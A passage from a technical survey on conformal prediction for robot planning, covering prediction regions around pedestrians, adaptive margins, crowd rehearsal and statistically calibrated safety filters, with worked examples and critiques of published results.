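With equal weights, every disc would have the same radius, so the robot would keep as far from a person's predicted position in an eighth of a second as from their predicted position in two seconds. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore use a separate set of trajectories to choose the weights, adding up to one, that make the (1 − ε) quantile of the scores as small as possible. If two steps have weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and q is 0.15, the radii are 0.2 and 0.6 metres.

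Because the weights add up to one, this choice minimises the harmonic mean of the radii, which depends mostly on the smallest ones. The method therefore prioritises shrinking discs that are already small, usually those for the near future. This suits a robot that replans, because its next movement depends most on these discs.

The exact optimisation includes a yes-or-no variable for every step of every trajectory. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that an easier problem without those variables has the same minimum. With 50 pedestrian trajectories, the easier problem took about 0.2 seconds to solve, compared with 0.5 for the exact one.

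They tested the method on ORCA pedestrians with the same type of forecaster, using 50 trajectories to choose the weights and 596 to calibrate. Over 100 random splits, average coverage was 95.6 per cent for the new discs and 99.5 per cent for the union bound, with a target of 95. For forecasts of a fighter jet's altitude, the figures were 95.3 and 99.3 per cent. The method shrank the pedestrian discs more than the jet's altitude bands, probably because pedestrian errors include more extreme values, and the size of the union bound depends on those extremes.

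Using more data for the weights leaves less for calibration. In the jet test, using 400 trajectories for the weights instead of 100 made the regions slightly smaller, but true coverage varied more from one split to another.

All these discs come from forecasts made at one moment. The closed-loop theorem instead requires the score to be the largest scaled error among the one-step forecasts made throughout the run.

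### When a car may turn either way

A disc is a poor prediction region for a car approaching a junction. If the forecaster expects the car to go straight on, a disc that also covers left and right turns includes a lot of road the car will never use. *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates* (Tumu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) replaces the disc with several smaller shapes.

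Their software first estimates where forecast errors are most concentrated and groups those areas into clusters. It fits one convex shape, such as an ellipse or a polygon, around each cluster. Each shape gives a new error a score, which is low if the error lies well inside the shape. The error's overall score is the lowest of these, because it has to lie in only one shape. The software then calibrates this score on fresh data, which enlarges or shrinks all the shapes until together they have the required coverage. For a whole path, it finds the overall score at each step, scales these scores, and takes the highest.

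In simulation, a car went straight, left or right with equal probability, and the forecaster predicted its position up to five seconds ahead. With 3,333 examples for fitting and 3,333 for calibration, the polygons for the five-second prediction covered 68.9 per cent less area than a single circle with the same 90 per cent coverage target. Ellipses covered 66.9 per cent less and rectangles 59.4 per cent less. Simple shapes matter because the planner checks its path against them many times a second. It can treat each shape as a separate obstacle.

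A 90 per cent region could leave out left turns altogether if only 5 per cent of cars turned left, because the software adds the most concentrated areas first and stops at the coverage target. The shapes also sit in the same place around every forecast, so a car already in the left-turn lane still gets a region for turning right. Calibrating each lane separately would deal with the second problem, but it would help with the first only in lanes where left turns are common.

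### When the robot has no safe plan

Suppose a pedestrian is walking down the middle of a corridor 4 metres wide, and the robot needs half a metre of clearance, measured from its centre. Once the radius of the pedestrian's disc reaches 1.5 metres, the robot has no room to pass and stops. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. Stopping may still violate the constraint, because the pedestrian's disc can move over the robot. The optimiser can also fail to find a plan that exists, because the free space around people has holes in it.

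Several later papers leave this problem open. The regions in *When Environments Shift* also allow for distribution shift, but its closed-loop guarantee still assumes a feasible plan at every step. The safety result in *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) makes the same assumption. Its method saves computing time by using compute-intensive forecasters only for the obstacles most likely to cause a collision. The planner also ignores obstacles with negligible estimated risk, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

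A robot can run out of acceptable plans even if nobody behaves unusually. At time zero, the disc for a pedestrian's position at step 20 may leave the robot's destination free. Two steps later, a new forecast shifts the disc slightly and covers the destination. The robot then has no acceptable plan, even if the new disc is smaller.

Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, solve this by keeping the old discs. If the old and new discs both contain the pedestrian, the pedestrian must be where they overlap, so the robot has to avoid only the overlap. For each future step τ, the controller requires

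max over s ≤ t of [c(x_τ, Ŷ_τ|s) − L × C_τ|s] ≥ 0,

which means that the robot's position has to be safe according to at least one forecast made so far. New forecasts can only add to the free space, so whatever remains of the previous plan is always still allowed. If the controller finds a plan at time zero, it will therefore have one at every later step. (*Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) proves a similar result for random disturbances to the robot's own motion.)

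This argument needs all 210 discs of a 20-step run to hold at the same time. At a 90 per cent target, the union bound would require at least 2,099 calibration scenes. Stamouli and colleagues had 610, so they used a single score. They divided the error for each of the 210 pairs by the largest training error for that pair, then took the largest result.

They compared their controller with Lindemann and colleagues' 2023 controller in a simulation with three pedestrians, where the robot had to reach a target at step 20. In the one test scene they describe, the older controller could no longer find a plan at step 2, because a new forecast put a pedestrian too close to the target. The new controller had a plan at every step.

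The pedestrians stayed inside the new regions in 973 of 1,000 test scenes and inside the older ones in 984. Stamouli and colleagues take the lower count as a sign that the new regions are tighter. Both counts are far above the 90 per cent target. The union bound explains this for the older method, but the new method calibrates a single score, which should give coverage close to 90 per cent, and chance would almost never raise it to 97. Coverage may be this high because the count included only some of the 210 discs.

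Keeping old discs is risky in the runs where coverage fails. If a pedestrian unexpectedly turns towards the robot's target, the latest forecast will show it, but the controller can still rely on an old forecast in which the target was free. If the old and new discs don't overlap, even with the clearance added, the constraint for that pedestrian disappears and the controller no longer keeps the robot away from them. This can happen only if at least one disc has missed the pedestrian, so a designer should make the robot brake when it does.

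The method also needs a plan for the whole run at the start. In the CARLA test, no such plan existed with the older discs, so the method might never have started.

A robot can also avoid freezing by waiting for people to pass. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that works out when each location on a map will be free. A doorway might be free between 3 and 8 seconds from now at 90 per cent confidence, but only between 4 and 6 seconds from now at 99 per cent. The planner looks for the route that reaches the goal earliest and, among equally fast routes, prefers the one with higher confidence.

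The confidence at a location is the share of calibration errors no larger than its distance to the nearest forecast obstacle. For the 19 pedestrians at the start, a location 0.80 metres away would score 18/19, or about 95 per cent, although the conformal guarantee supports only 18/20, or 90 per cent. The guarantee for a whole path comes from the union bound, which adds up the risk at each step. If every step has 95 per cent confidence, the guarantee for a 20-step path is zero. The proof also assumes that the confidence levels are fixed, but the planner chooses them after seeing the forecasts. If the planner accepts lower levels only in scenes where the forecasts are poor, the true risk can exceed the bound.

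For robots that replan as they go, Liang and colleagues steadily lower the required confidence over the planning horizon. This shrinks the discs far in the future, which leaves room for a plan, while the next movement must still meet the strictest level. This fits the closed-loop theorem, in which only the next step's disc matters. That level has to be very strict, because a 95 per cent guarantee over 50 movements requires 99.9 per cent for each. Liang and colleagues instead control the average rate of misses over time, using a planner that adjusts its margins during the run.

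In the paper's example with three moving obstacles, this planner kept its confidence high, while a planner that checked confidence only after choosing its route collided between steps 9 and 12. The experiments show how this planner works, but they are individual runs without success rates, so they don't measure how often it avoids freezing or colliding.

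## Handle people who react to the robot

The margins around pedestrians described so far are valid only if the robot doesn't change how people move. Suppose a delivery robot is waiting beside a stream of pedestrians. Its margins come from recordings of people walking at 1.3 metres per second with no robot nearby. These margins are small enough to leave a gap, so the robot edges in. The next pedestrian sees it and stops immediately. A second later they are 1.3 metres short of their forecast position, well outside the margin's 0.74-metre radius. They are now standing in the path the robot had planned to take behind them.

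Recording new data with the robot present doesn't solve the problem. The new errors are larger, so the discs grow and the robot stays back. People then walk as they did before, the errors shrink, and after the next calibration the robot enters the gap again. Each new margin changes the robot's plan, which changes how people move, so the errors used to set the margin no longer apply.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this endogenous distribution shift because the robot itself causes it. They recalibrate as the controller changes, and give conditions under which the process converges. Robust calibration, which allows for any shift up to a fixed size, would require the designer to know how far each new plan shifts people's behaviour.

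### Adjust the margin after every step

One response is to let the robot correct its margin as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed failure level with one that changes after every forecast:

ε_{t+1} = ε_t + γ(ε − e_t).

Here ε is the target failure rate and ε_t is the level in use at step t. The error e_t is 1 if the truth fell outside the region and 0 otherwise. The step size γ sets how fast the level changes. A miss lowers the level, which enlarges the next region, and a hit raises the level slightly.

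*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule in an MPC controller, partly because a pedestrian may halt near a robot. At each step, the controller ranks recent forecast errors and takes the radius that matches the current level. It can't yet check a forecast for three steps ahead, so it updates the radius for that horizon using the forecast it made three steps ago.

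This example applies three updates using the 19 pedestrian errors from the start, with a target of ε = 0.1 and a step size of γ = 0.05. A real controller would add each new error to its list, but here the list stays fixed.

| Step | Level ε_t | Rank | Radius | New error | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 18 | 0.74 m | 1.10 m | Miss | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 19 | 1.30 m | 0.90 m | Hit | 0.060 |
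| 3 | 0.060 | 19 | 1.30 m | 1.40 m | Miss | 0.015 |

At a level of 0.015, the rank is 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the radius is infinite. Each hit raises the level by 0.005, so the radius stays infinite for seven steps. Dixit and colleagues instead cap the radius at the largest error physically possible in one step, which is finite because an obstacle's acceleration is limited.

With this target, nine hits cancel one miss, which is how the rule keeps the miss rate near 10 per cent. The proof is short. Once the level falls below zero, the radius is infinite and the next step must be a hit, so the level can never fall below −γ. Adding up all the updates then gives

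misses in T steps ≤ εT + (ε₁ + γ)/γ.

This guarantee holds however people behave, even if they are trying to fool the robot. Capping the radius preserves it only if no error can exceed the cap. Dixit and colleagues use the guarantee to prove that, if the controller finds a plan at every step, the probability of keeping a safe distance, averaged over T steps, is at least 1 − ε − (ε₁ + γ)/(Tγ).

However, the miss rate on one trip can differ greatly from the average over thousands of steps. In the example, the last term of the miss bound is 3, so the bound allows five misses in a 20-step crossing, or 25 per cent. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the last term is 21, which is more than the number of steps in the crossing.

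Longer trips don't solve this. Suppose a robot spends 180 steps in a quiet corridor, where every forecast is a hit, and then 20 steps in a crowd, where every forecast is a miss. With γ = 0.005, the level rises from 0.10 to 0.19 in the corridor and falls back to 0.10 in the crowd. The overall miss rate is exactly the promised 10 per cent, even though every forecast in the crowd was wrong.

A larger γ makes the radius react faster but also fluctuate more. In a follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès adapt the step size during use and derive bounds on coverage over shorter periods. Interpreting these as bounds on local coverage requires a smoothness assumption about the errors.

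In an experiment by Dixit and colleagues, a simulated drone had to dodge a frisbee in 1,000 runs at each failure level. At a level of 5 per cent, the drone avoided the frisbee in every run in which the controller had a plan, and passed it at an average distance of 2.74, compared with 4.97 for an earlier method. But the controller had a plan in only 80.9 per cent of runs, compared with 90.3 per cent for the earlier method. Dixit and colleagues attribute the runs without a plan to sudden changes in the size of the regions when the step size is too large. The experiment doesn't test interaction, because a frisbee doesn't react to a drone.

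### Adaptive margins in recent crowd tests

Newer results show how the long run can differ from a single encounter. In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) trained a robot to cross a simulated 12-metre square with 20 people in it, then tested it in crowds that moved differently from those in training. The prediction regions are ellipses that stretch in the direction where recent forecasts have been worst, and the 2022 method adjusts their size.

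The table gives one-step coverage when a stream of fast walkers crossed the robot's route. The target was 90 per cent, and each step lasted a quarter of a second.

| Step | Circles | Ellipses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| 40 | 52.3% | 74.0% |
| 80 | 91.4% | 89.7% |

Both methods appear to work if you look only at steps 10 and 80. The drop is only partly due to the update rule. Li and colleagues also limit the size of the regions so that the robot can navigate, and the nominal coverage guarantee no longer holds under that limit.

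With ellipses, the robot collided in 21.4 per cent of these crossings, which is still unsafe but better than the 26.8 per cent for GenSafeNav, an earlier system that uses circles. Ellipses helped, but some of the improvement came from training that penalised the worst episodes more heavily, since circles with the same training led to collisions in 25.5 per cent of these crossings. In familiar crowds, the robot collided in 2.2 per cent of crossings with ellipses and 2.7 per cent with GenSafeNav.

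Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, tackle the other weakness, the assumption that the controller always finds a plan. Their controller may propose a path that enters the adaptive discs, but a separate check tests the path before the robot moves. If it fails, the software tries a list of fallback movements, such as holding still, slowing down or turning while braking. If none of those passes either, the robot brakes anyway and the software records that step as uncertified. The long-run bound is

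rate of unsafe steps ≤ ε + r_T + rate of steps with missed pedestrians + rate of uncertified steps,

where r_T shrinks towards zero as the number of steps T grows. This is more honest than assuming a plan, but if a tenth of steps are uncertified, the bound gets ten percentage points worse. The term r_T also shrinks very slowly, roughly as 1/log T, so halving it takes the square of the number of steps.

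The discs can also be large. Guo and colleagues combine everyone's errors into a single score, the square root of the sum of the squared errors, and use the resulting threshold as the margin for each person. If ten people are each 0.3 metres from their forecast positions, the score is 0.95 metres.

### Rehearse with a simulated crowd

Adaptive methods learn from people's reactions after they happen. Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction, which Huang and colleagues developed for the crowd-navigation task described at the start, is meant to anticipate them. Before each move, the robot does the following.

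1. It forecasts everyone's path and plans a route with no conformal margin.
2. It simulates the crowd several times from people's current positions, assuming that it will follow this route. The simulated people have random goals and steer around the robot and each other.
3. It measures the forecaster's errors in these simulations and computes a conformal radius for each future step.
4. It plans again with these radii, with a penalty for straying far from the previous route.
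5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the route and radii settle or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds, then sets off.

The margin therefore adapts to both the scene in front of the robot and its planned route. In one example, the radius grew while the robot passed through the crowd and shrank afterwards.

Huang and colleagues compared the method with fixed margins calibrated on people-only simulations and with a version of adaptive conformal prediction that counts a miss whenever anyone leaves their disc. They ran 100 simulated test cases with ten people. The robot replanned either after every five steps or after each step. Each forecast covered five steps (1.25 seconds), with a 95 per cent target at each step. Coverage here is the share of people who stayed inside all five of their discs. By the union bound, the per-step targets imply coverage of at least 75 per cent.

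| Method | Replans after | Success | Coverage | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins | 5 steps | 99% | 85% | 11.35 s |
| Adaptive | 5 steps | 98% | 91% | 11.66 s |
| Interaction-aware | 5 steps | 98% | 93% | 11.12 s |
| Fixed margins | 1 step | 100% | 82% | 11.25 s |
| Adaptive | 1 step | 96% | 96% | 12.95 s |
| Interaction-aware | 1 step | 97% | 90% | 11.33 s |

Rehearsing improved coverage over fixed margins without slowing the robot much. With frequent replanning, the adaptive method achieved higher coverage but added more than a second and a half to each trip. Better coverage didn't lead to fewer collisions, though. The robot with fixed margins reached its goal safely in 199 of 200 runs and the interaction-aware robot in 195, but the difference is too small to show that either is safer. The simulated people were all trying to avoid the robot, which may have hidden the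 effect of a poor margin.

### Whom the rehearsal guarantee covers

The theorem behind this method guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − εNH for N people and H forecast steps. With ten people, five steps and ε = 0.05, this lower bound is −1.5, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

A stricter level would fix the arithmetic, but the guarantee would still apply to simulated people. Huang and colleagues use the same algorithm, ORCA, to control the crowds in both the rehearsals and the tests. They think this is why one round of rehearsal worked about as well as ten, and they expect real people to require more rounds. More rounds may not be enough, because they make the route consistent with the simulator. If simulated pedestrians swerve where real ones stop, the robot will end up with a margin suited to swerving.

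The calibration also pools the errors of everyone in a simulation and treats them as exchangeable with the next person's error. People in one scene react to the same robot and to each other, so their errors can rise together. The software also cuts each simulation into overlapping time windows, which adds errors from the same crowd. Huang and colleagues found that two simulations were enough for ten people in their tests. If only whole simulations count as independent cases, two can guarantee at most 67 per cent coverage. Scoring each simulation by its largest error over all people and steps would avoid both the pooling and the union bound, but it would require more simulations.

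Finally, the theorem requires the loop to converge, meaning that the last route leads to the same behaviour as the one before it. For the robot at the edge of the stream, the loop might never converge, because people stop when the margin is small and walk on when it is large. The software then stops at its iteration limit, and the robot follows a route with a margin calculated for a different route. When the controller finds no route at all, it reuses an old one, and Huang and colleagues note that the guarantee no longer holds if this continues past the forecast horizon.

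### Limit how much a new plan can change

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) seek a guarantee for every new plan, including those made before the loop settles. They start with a radius r₀ known to be safe, usually a very large one. The robot carries out the resulting plan many times while the team records how people move. Calibration on these recordings gives q_j, the radius the current plan needed. The next plan will change people's behaviour, so the team enlarges q_j by the most that this change could add to the forecast error.

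This requires a limit on people's reactions. The sensitivity assumption is that if no control input changes by more than d between two plans, nobody's position at any time changes by more than βd. The new radius then has to satisfy

r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + β × (largest change in any control input).

But the new plan depends on the new radius, so both sides contain unknowns. One solution is to search for the smallest radius that works, which means computing a plan for each candidate. The quicker solution is to assume that the planner also reacts smoothly, with inputs that change by at most L for each metre of radius. Multiplying the two limits gives κ = βL. If the radius changes by one metre, people's positions change by at most κ metres. The requirement becomes r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ|r_{j+1} − r_j|, and for κ below 1 its smallest solution is

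- r_{j+1} = (q_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ) if q_j ≤ r_j,
- r_{j+1} = (q_j − κr_j)/(1 − κ) if q_j > r_j.

Suppose the robot starts with a radius of 2 metres, the recordings show that 0.80 metres would have been enough, and κ is 0.25. The next radius is (0.80 + 0.50)/1.25 = 1.04 metres. Adopting 0.80 would ignore how people respond when the robot comes closer. If the next recordings show that 1.10 metres is needed, the second formula raises the radius to 1.12. The radius should increase only through chance in the sample, so a large increase would be a sign that the team had underestimated people's reactions.

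If a plan exists, each new plan is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, except with probability δ over the recordings. The radius also converges if κ is below one third. Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance to the final radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is two thirds when κ is 0.25 and 3 when κ is 0.6.

In the first experiment, a simulated car passed a pedestrian who moved away from it, a reaction the forecaster ignored by design. The target was 90 per cent coverage, with 1,000 runs per round. With the enlargement, the radius shrank and settled near 0.78 metres, and coverage stayed at the target. When the team recalibrated without the enlargement, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had stabilised. When the team calibrated only once, which gave a radius of 0.54 metres, coverage also fell sharply and never recovered.

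In the second experiment, a simulated drone flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five rounds, although κ was 0.6, above the limit for convergence. This may be because, according to the proof, the multiplier is only 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75, while the radius is shrinking. The test can't show that the enlargement makes flight safer, because no method had a collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had been trained to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour.

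The weak point is β, because its general formula adds up the effects of a change over all the steps, and small reactions can compound. If each step magnifies a difference in someone's position by 5 per cent, the sum for 50 steps is 209, compared with 50 if nothing is magnified. A designer can estimate β from data instead, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

People also make sudden decisions. If the robot arrives a tenth of a second earlier, the pedestrian may wait instead of crossing, and end up metres from where they would have been. No moderate β is valid when such a small change in the plan changes behaviour this much. Yet a designer most wants to cover this case, where the pedestrian stops because the robot edges into the gap.

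The method also needs a lot of data. Twenty rounds of the car experiment take 20,000 runs, which is easy in simulation but hard at a real crossing. With δ = 0.05 for each round, the union bound gives almost no guarantee that all 19 updates are safe. The basic method fixes the robot's movements for a whole run, so the car doesn't replan when it sees someone stop.

### Choose by what can be known

| | Adaptive updates | Rehearsal | Robust updates |
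|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer needs | A stream of forecast errors | A realistic simulator of people | A safe first radius, a limit on reactions and many runs of each plan |
| When the guarantee holds | On average over a long run | For one plan, after the loop converges | For each new plan, except with probability δ |
| How it fails | Misses cluster in the hardest encounters | Real people differ from simulated ones | Someone reacts more sharply than the limit allows |

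For a robot that enters unfamiliar crowds, the adaptive update requires the fewest assumptions, and a check like the one in *CoCoNav* gives the robot a fallback when no plan passes. The designer should still measure coverage separately for close encounters, because average coverage can hide a drop like the one at step 40.

Rehearsal suits places where the team has recordings of people reacting to a robot and can test the simulator against them. It also lets early mistakes happen in simulation rather than around people. In the car experiment, recalibrating without an enlargement made coverage collapse, which would have put people at risk if the pedestrians had been real.

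Robust updates suit a robot that repeats the same manoeuvre, such as a vehicle that passes the same crossing all day, and can change its plan gradually. If the team can't justify a limit on how people react, it would do better to keep the large first radius and accept a slower robot.

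## Bound errors in learned dynamics and perception

The margins around pedestrians rely on the robot knowing how it moves and where everything is now. Many robots learn both from data. One neural network may predict how a car responds to its controls, and another may find the lorry ahead in a camera image. Conformal prediction can bound both networks' errors. Designers often build the bound into a safety filter, a component that overrides any proposed action that would lead towards an unsafe state.

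### Two kinds of safety filter

A control barrier function h is a number that is zero or more when the robot is safe. The filter stops h from falling too fast:

rate of change of h ≥ −a × h,

where a is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The closer the robot gets to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly it may approach it. If the controller proposes an action that breaks this rule, the filter substitutes the nearest action that satisfies it.

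Suppose a car is approaching a parked lorry and must stay at least 2 metres away. Then h is the gap minus 2 metres. Assume the filter controls the car's speed directly and a is 0.5 per second. When the car is 12 metres from the lorry, h is 10 metres and the car may drive at up to 5 metres per second. At 4 metres, h is 2 metres and the limit is 1 metre per second.

The other common filter uses a reachability value function V. For each state, V is the smallest clearance that the robot will have from then on if it does everything it can to stay safe. The filter lets the controller act as long as

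V(next state) > 0,

and otherwise hands over to a safe policy, which for the car means braking. At 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 10 metres to stop. If the next action would leave it 13 metres from the lorry, it could still stop 1 metre outside the 2-metre limit, so V is 1 and the filter does nothing. If the next action would leave it 11.9 metres away, V is −0.1 and the filter brakes now.

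### Tighten the rule by the model's error

Both rules depend on a model of how the robot moves. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, allow for errors in that model. They record a number of runs and score each one by the model's largest error at any moment, measured in the rate at which the state changes. Ranking these scores gives a threshold q, and the filter then requires

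predicted rate of change of h + a × h ≥ G × q,

where G is the size of the gradient of h, the most that h can change per unit change in the state. For the lorry, G is 1. If q is 0.5 metres per second, the car may drive at 4.5 metres per second when it is 12 metres away, instead of 5. Its speed limit now reaches zero at 3 metres from the lorry instead of 2.

A model error of at most q can lower the rate of change of h by at most G × q, and the filter already includes a margin of that size. The true h therefore satisfies the original rule, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−at), which never reaches zero. Since the score covers a whole run, as the episode score does for household tasks, a robot that starts in the safe set stays there for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε.

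The theorem also requires that some action satisfies the tightened rule in every state. A car that can't reverse fails this requirement within 3 metres of the lorry, where the rule tells it to back away. Hsu and Tsukamoto deal with such shortfalls by calibrating a second time, on runs with the tightened filter. If s is the threshold for the largest shortfall in a run, then

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−at) − (s/a)(1 − e^(−at))

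with probability at least 1 − ε₁ − ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the failure levels of the two calibrations. If s is 0.1 metres per second and the car starts at h = 10, this keeps h above zero for about 7.9 seconds. After that, the car could end up as much as 20 centimetres inside its 2-metre limit.

Hsu and Tsukamoto tested their controllers on four simulated benchmark systems, using calibration data without measurement noise. Calibrating on a real robot would require estimating the true rate of change from noisy sensor data, and errors in that estimate would affect the scores.

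### The filter changes the errors

Hsu and Tsukamoto assume that the model's errors in a new run are exchangeable with those in the calibration runs. But the calibration runs were recorded with one controller, and the filter leads the robot to other states and actions. The threshold q also determines how strongly the filter intervenes, so the problem is circular, as it is with pedestrians who react to the robot, except that here the robot's own behaviour changes.

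*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a conformal filter makes a safe system unsafe. The state x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. The model predicts that x changes at a rate equal to the control input u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, which has the opposite sign. The original controller always applies u = −0.3, which moves x up, away from 0, so every calibration run is safe.

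For a 90 per cent target over runs of two seconds, calibration gives a margin of 1.34. The model wrongly predicts that the original input moves x towards the edge, so the filter replaces it with an input of at least 0.84. The new input does move x towards the edge, and every run leaves the safe set within a second. The model's error now exceeds 2.5 in every run, so the margin's coverage is zero. A larger margin wouldn't help, because at the edge the filter's input equals the margin and the model's error is twice the margin.

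Few models are this wrong, but the example shows that the theorem's guarantee can fail completely when the calibration runs come from a different controller. To prevent this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the filter in rounds and enlarge q each time, as they did with the margins around pedestrians. Each new filter gets the same kind of guarantee. The first filter needs no guarantee, so the first recordings may include accidents.

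The enlargement again requires a limit on how sensitive the model's error is to a change of filter. The general formula for this limit grows exponentially with the length of the run. In the example with the wrong direction, no enlargement is sufficient because the error grows faster than the margin.

### Fall back when the forecast looks unfamiliar

A controller can also stop using its learned model when the situation looks unfamiliar. Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, built such a controller, SODA-MPC, for a car at a pedestrian crossing. They assume the car's dynamics are known and use the learned model to predict how the pedestrian will move.

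Ten small networks each forecast a pedestrian's position, and the score is the variance of their forecasts in the direction where they disagree most. If the score is below a conformal threshold, the car plans around the average forecast. Otherwise, it avoids everywhere the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. If a pedestrian behaves like those in the data, each forecast triggers the fallback with probability at most ε. The theory doesn't limit how often the networks agree on a wrong forecast. In tests calibrated for a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent, the actual rate was 4.4 per cent, and the detector recognised 91.3 per cent of the unfamiliar behaviour.

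In that behaviour, a pedestrian walked normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran at the car, as if to fake an insurance claim. SODA-MPC never collided in these simulations, but the 2023 controller with fixed conformal discs did. Contreras and colleagues ran 20 simulations of each type, so having no collisions rules out only collision rates above about 21 per cent at δ = 0.01. With normal pedestrians, SODA-MPC got past in 60 per cent of runs, against 70 per cent for the same car without the fallback. A car that always used the fallback avoided collisions but never reached its goal.

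A second test shows that the guarantee for single forecasts does not extend to whole walks. Contreras and colleagues applied their detector to Trajectron++, a large forecasting model, again with a false-alarm rate of about 4 per cent per forecast. When they counted a walk as unfamiliar if any forecast in it passed the threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 13.9 per cent of 6,230 normal walks.

### Check a learned value function

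The work needed to compute V exactly grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so designers of complex robots train a neural network to approximate it. The network may output a clearance of 1 metre for a state from which the safe policy crashes.

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) verifies the set of states whose learned value is above a chosen level. Suppose a team draws 500 states at random from such a set and simulates the safe policy from each. If no run fails, at least 99.1 per cent of the set is safe, with 99 per cent confidence (δ = 0.01). If five runs fail, the lower bound is 97.4 per cent. The team can raise the level to exclude states that fail, but then it needs fresh states for the final test.

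This kind of guarantee applies to a state drawn at random from the set, but a robot doesn't visit states at random. A filter switches to the safe policy when the learned value approaches the chosen level. If the unsafe 1 per cent of states lies along that boundary, the robot may encounter those states in most of its emergencies.

### Calibrate the switch between controllers

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, calibrate the moment at which the filter takes over. They take one state from each of 10,000 recorded runs and simulate the safe policy from there. The score is the amount by which the learned value exceeds the value that the policy actually achieves, or zero if it doesn't. The filter then hands over when

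V(next state) − q ≤ 0.

If deployment states were exchangeable with the calibration states, the achieved value in each state would be at least V − q with probability 1 − ε. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the states may not be exchangeable, because the calibration recordings come from a filter that switched at zero and the new filter switches earlier.

They tested five separately trained networks on a simulated road, where a car had to overtake one vehicle while another came towards it. The table shows in how many of 50 runs the car hit another vehicle or left the road, with ε = 0.06.

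| Filter | Margin q | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 23 |
| Network 1 | 1.61 | 4 |
| Network 2 | 2.37 | 11 |
| Network 3 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Network 4 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Network 5 | 1.16 | 3 |
| All five, choosing again at every step | one each | 2 |
| All five, keeping the first choice | one each | 3 |

The networks with larger margins had more violations. A large q shows that a network often overestimates safety, and the margin didn't make up for this. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that network 2's margin made the safe policy take over so early that it reached states unlike those in training. A designer could have picked network 3 by comparing only the margins.

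The ensemble did about as well as its best members, even though one member was poor. Its rule is permissive, though, because the original controller keeps control as long as any one of the five networks predicts that the next state is safe. Each bound can fail 6 per cent of the time, so by the union bound the chance that at least one fails is up to 30 per cent.

Because of the shift, Tabbara and colleagues add a second stage that tests the finished system. They fix the switching rule, run the system from N fresh starting states and count the k runs that reach a failure. Their theorem gives the probability of a safe run as a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. The proof sets the conformal failure level after counting the failures, which the standard conformal theorem doesn't allow. But the δ-quantile of this distribution is still a valid guarantee, because it equals the usual binomial lower bound.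 For the ensemble's two violations in 50 runs, this bound is only 84 per cent at δ = 0.01. At the same violation rate, about 1,000 runs would raise it to 94 per cent.

### Adapt the switch during use

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) present ACoFi in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. The method adjusts the switching threshold after every step with the adaptive update used for pedestrian forecasts. The filter predicts an action's safety value, carries out the action and computes a revised value from the next camera image. If the prediction overestimated safety by more than the current margin, the margin tends to grow.

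The guarantee is an average over a run of T steps. The share of steps at which the next learned value falls below the predicted lower bound is at most ε plus a term that shrinks as 1/T. With ε = 0.2 and the paper's step size of 0.05, the guarantee allows about 137 such steps in a run of 600. As with pedestrian forecasts, these misses can cluster in the hardest moments.

The guarantee also applies to the learned value, not the real clearance. If the network overlooks an obstacle in both images, its two values may agree, and the filter will treat the prediction as accurate. ACoFi also does not certify the safe policy that takes over. Huriot and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the result a soft guarantee.

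In the harder test, a simulated car used a camera to navigate around fixed and movable obstacles. The table shows averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. A step counts as unsafe if the learned value is negative.

| Controller | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, ε = 0.2 | 36.0 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, ε = 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

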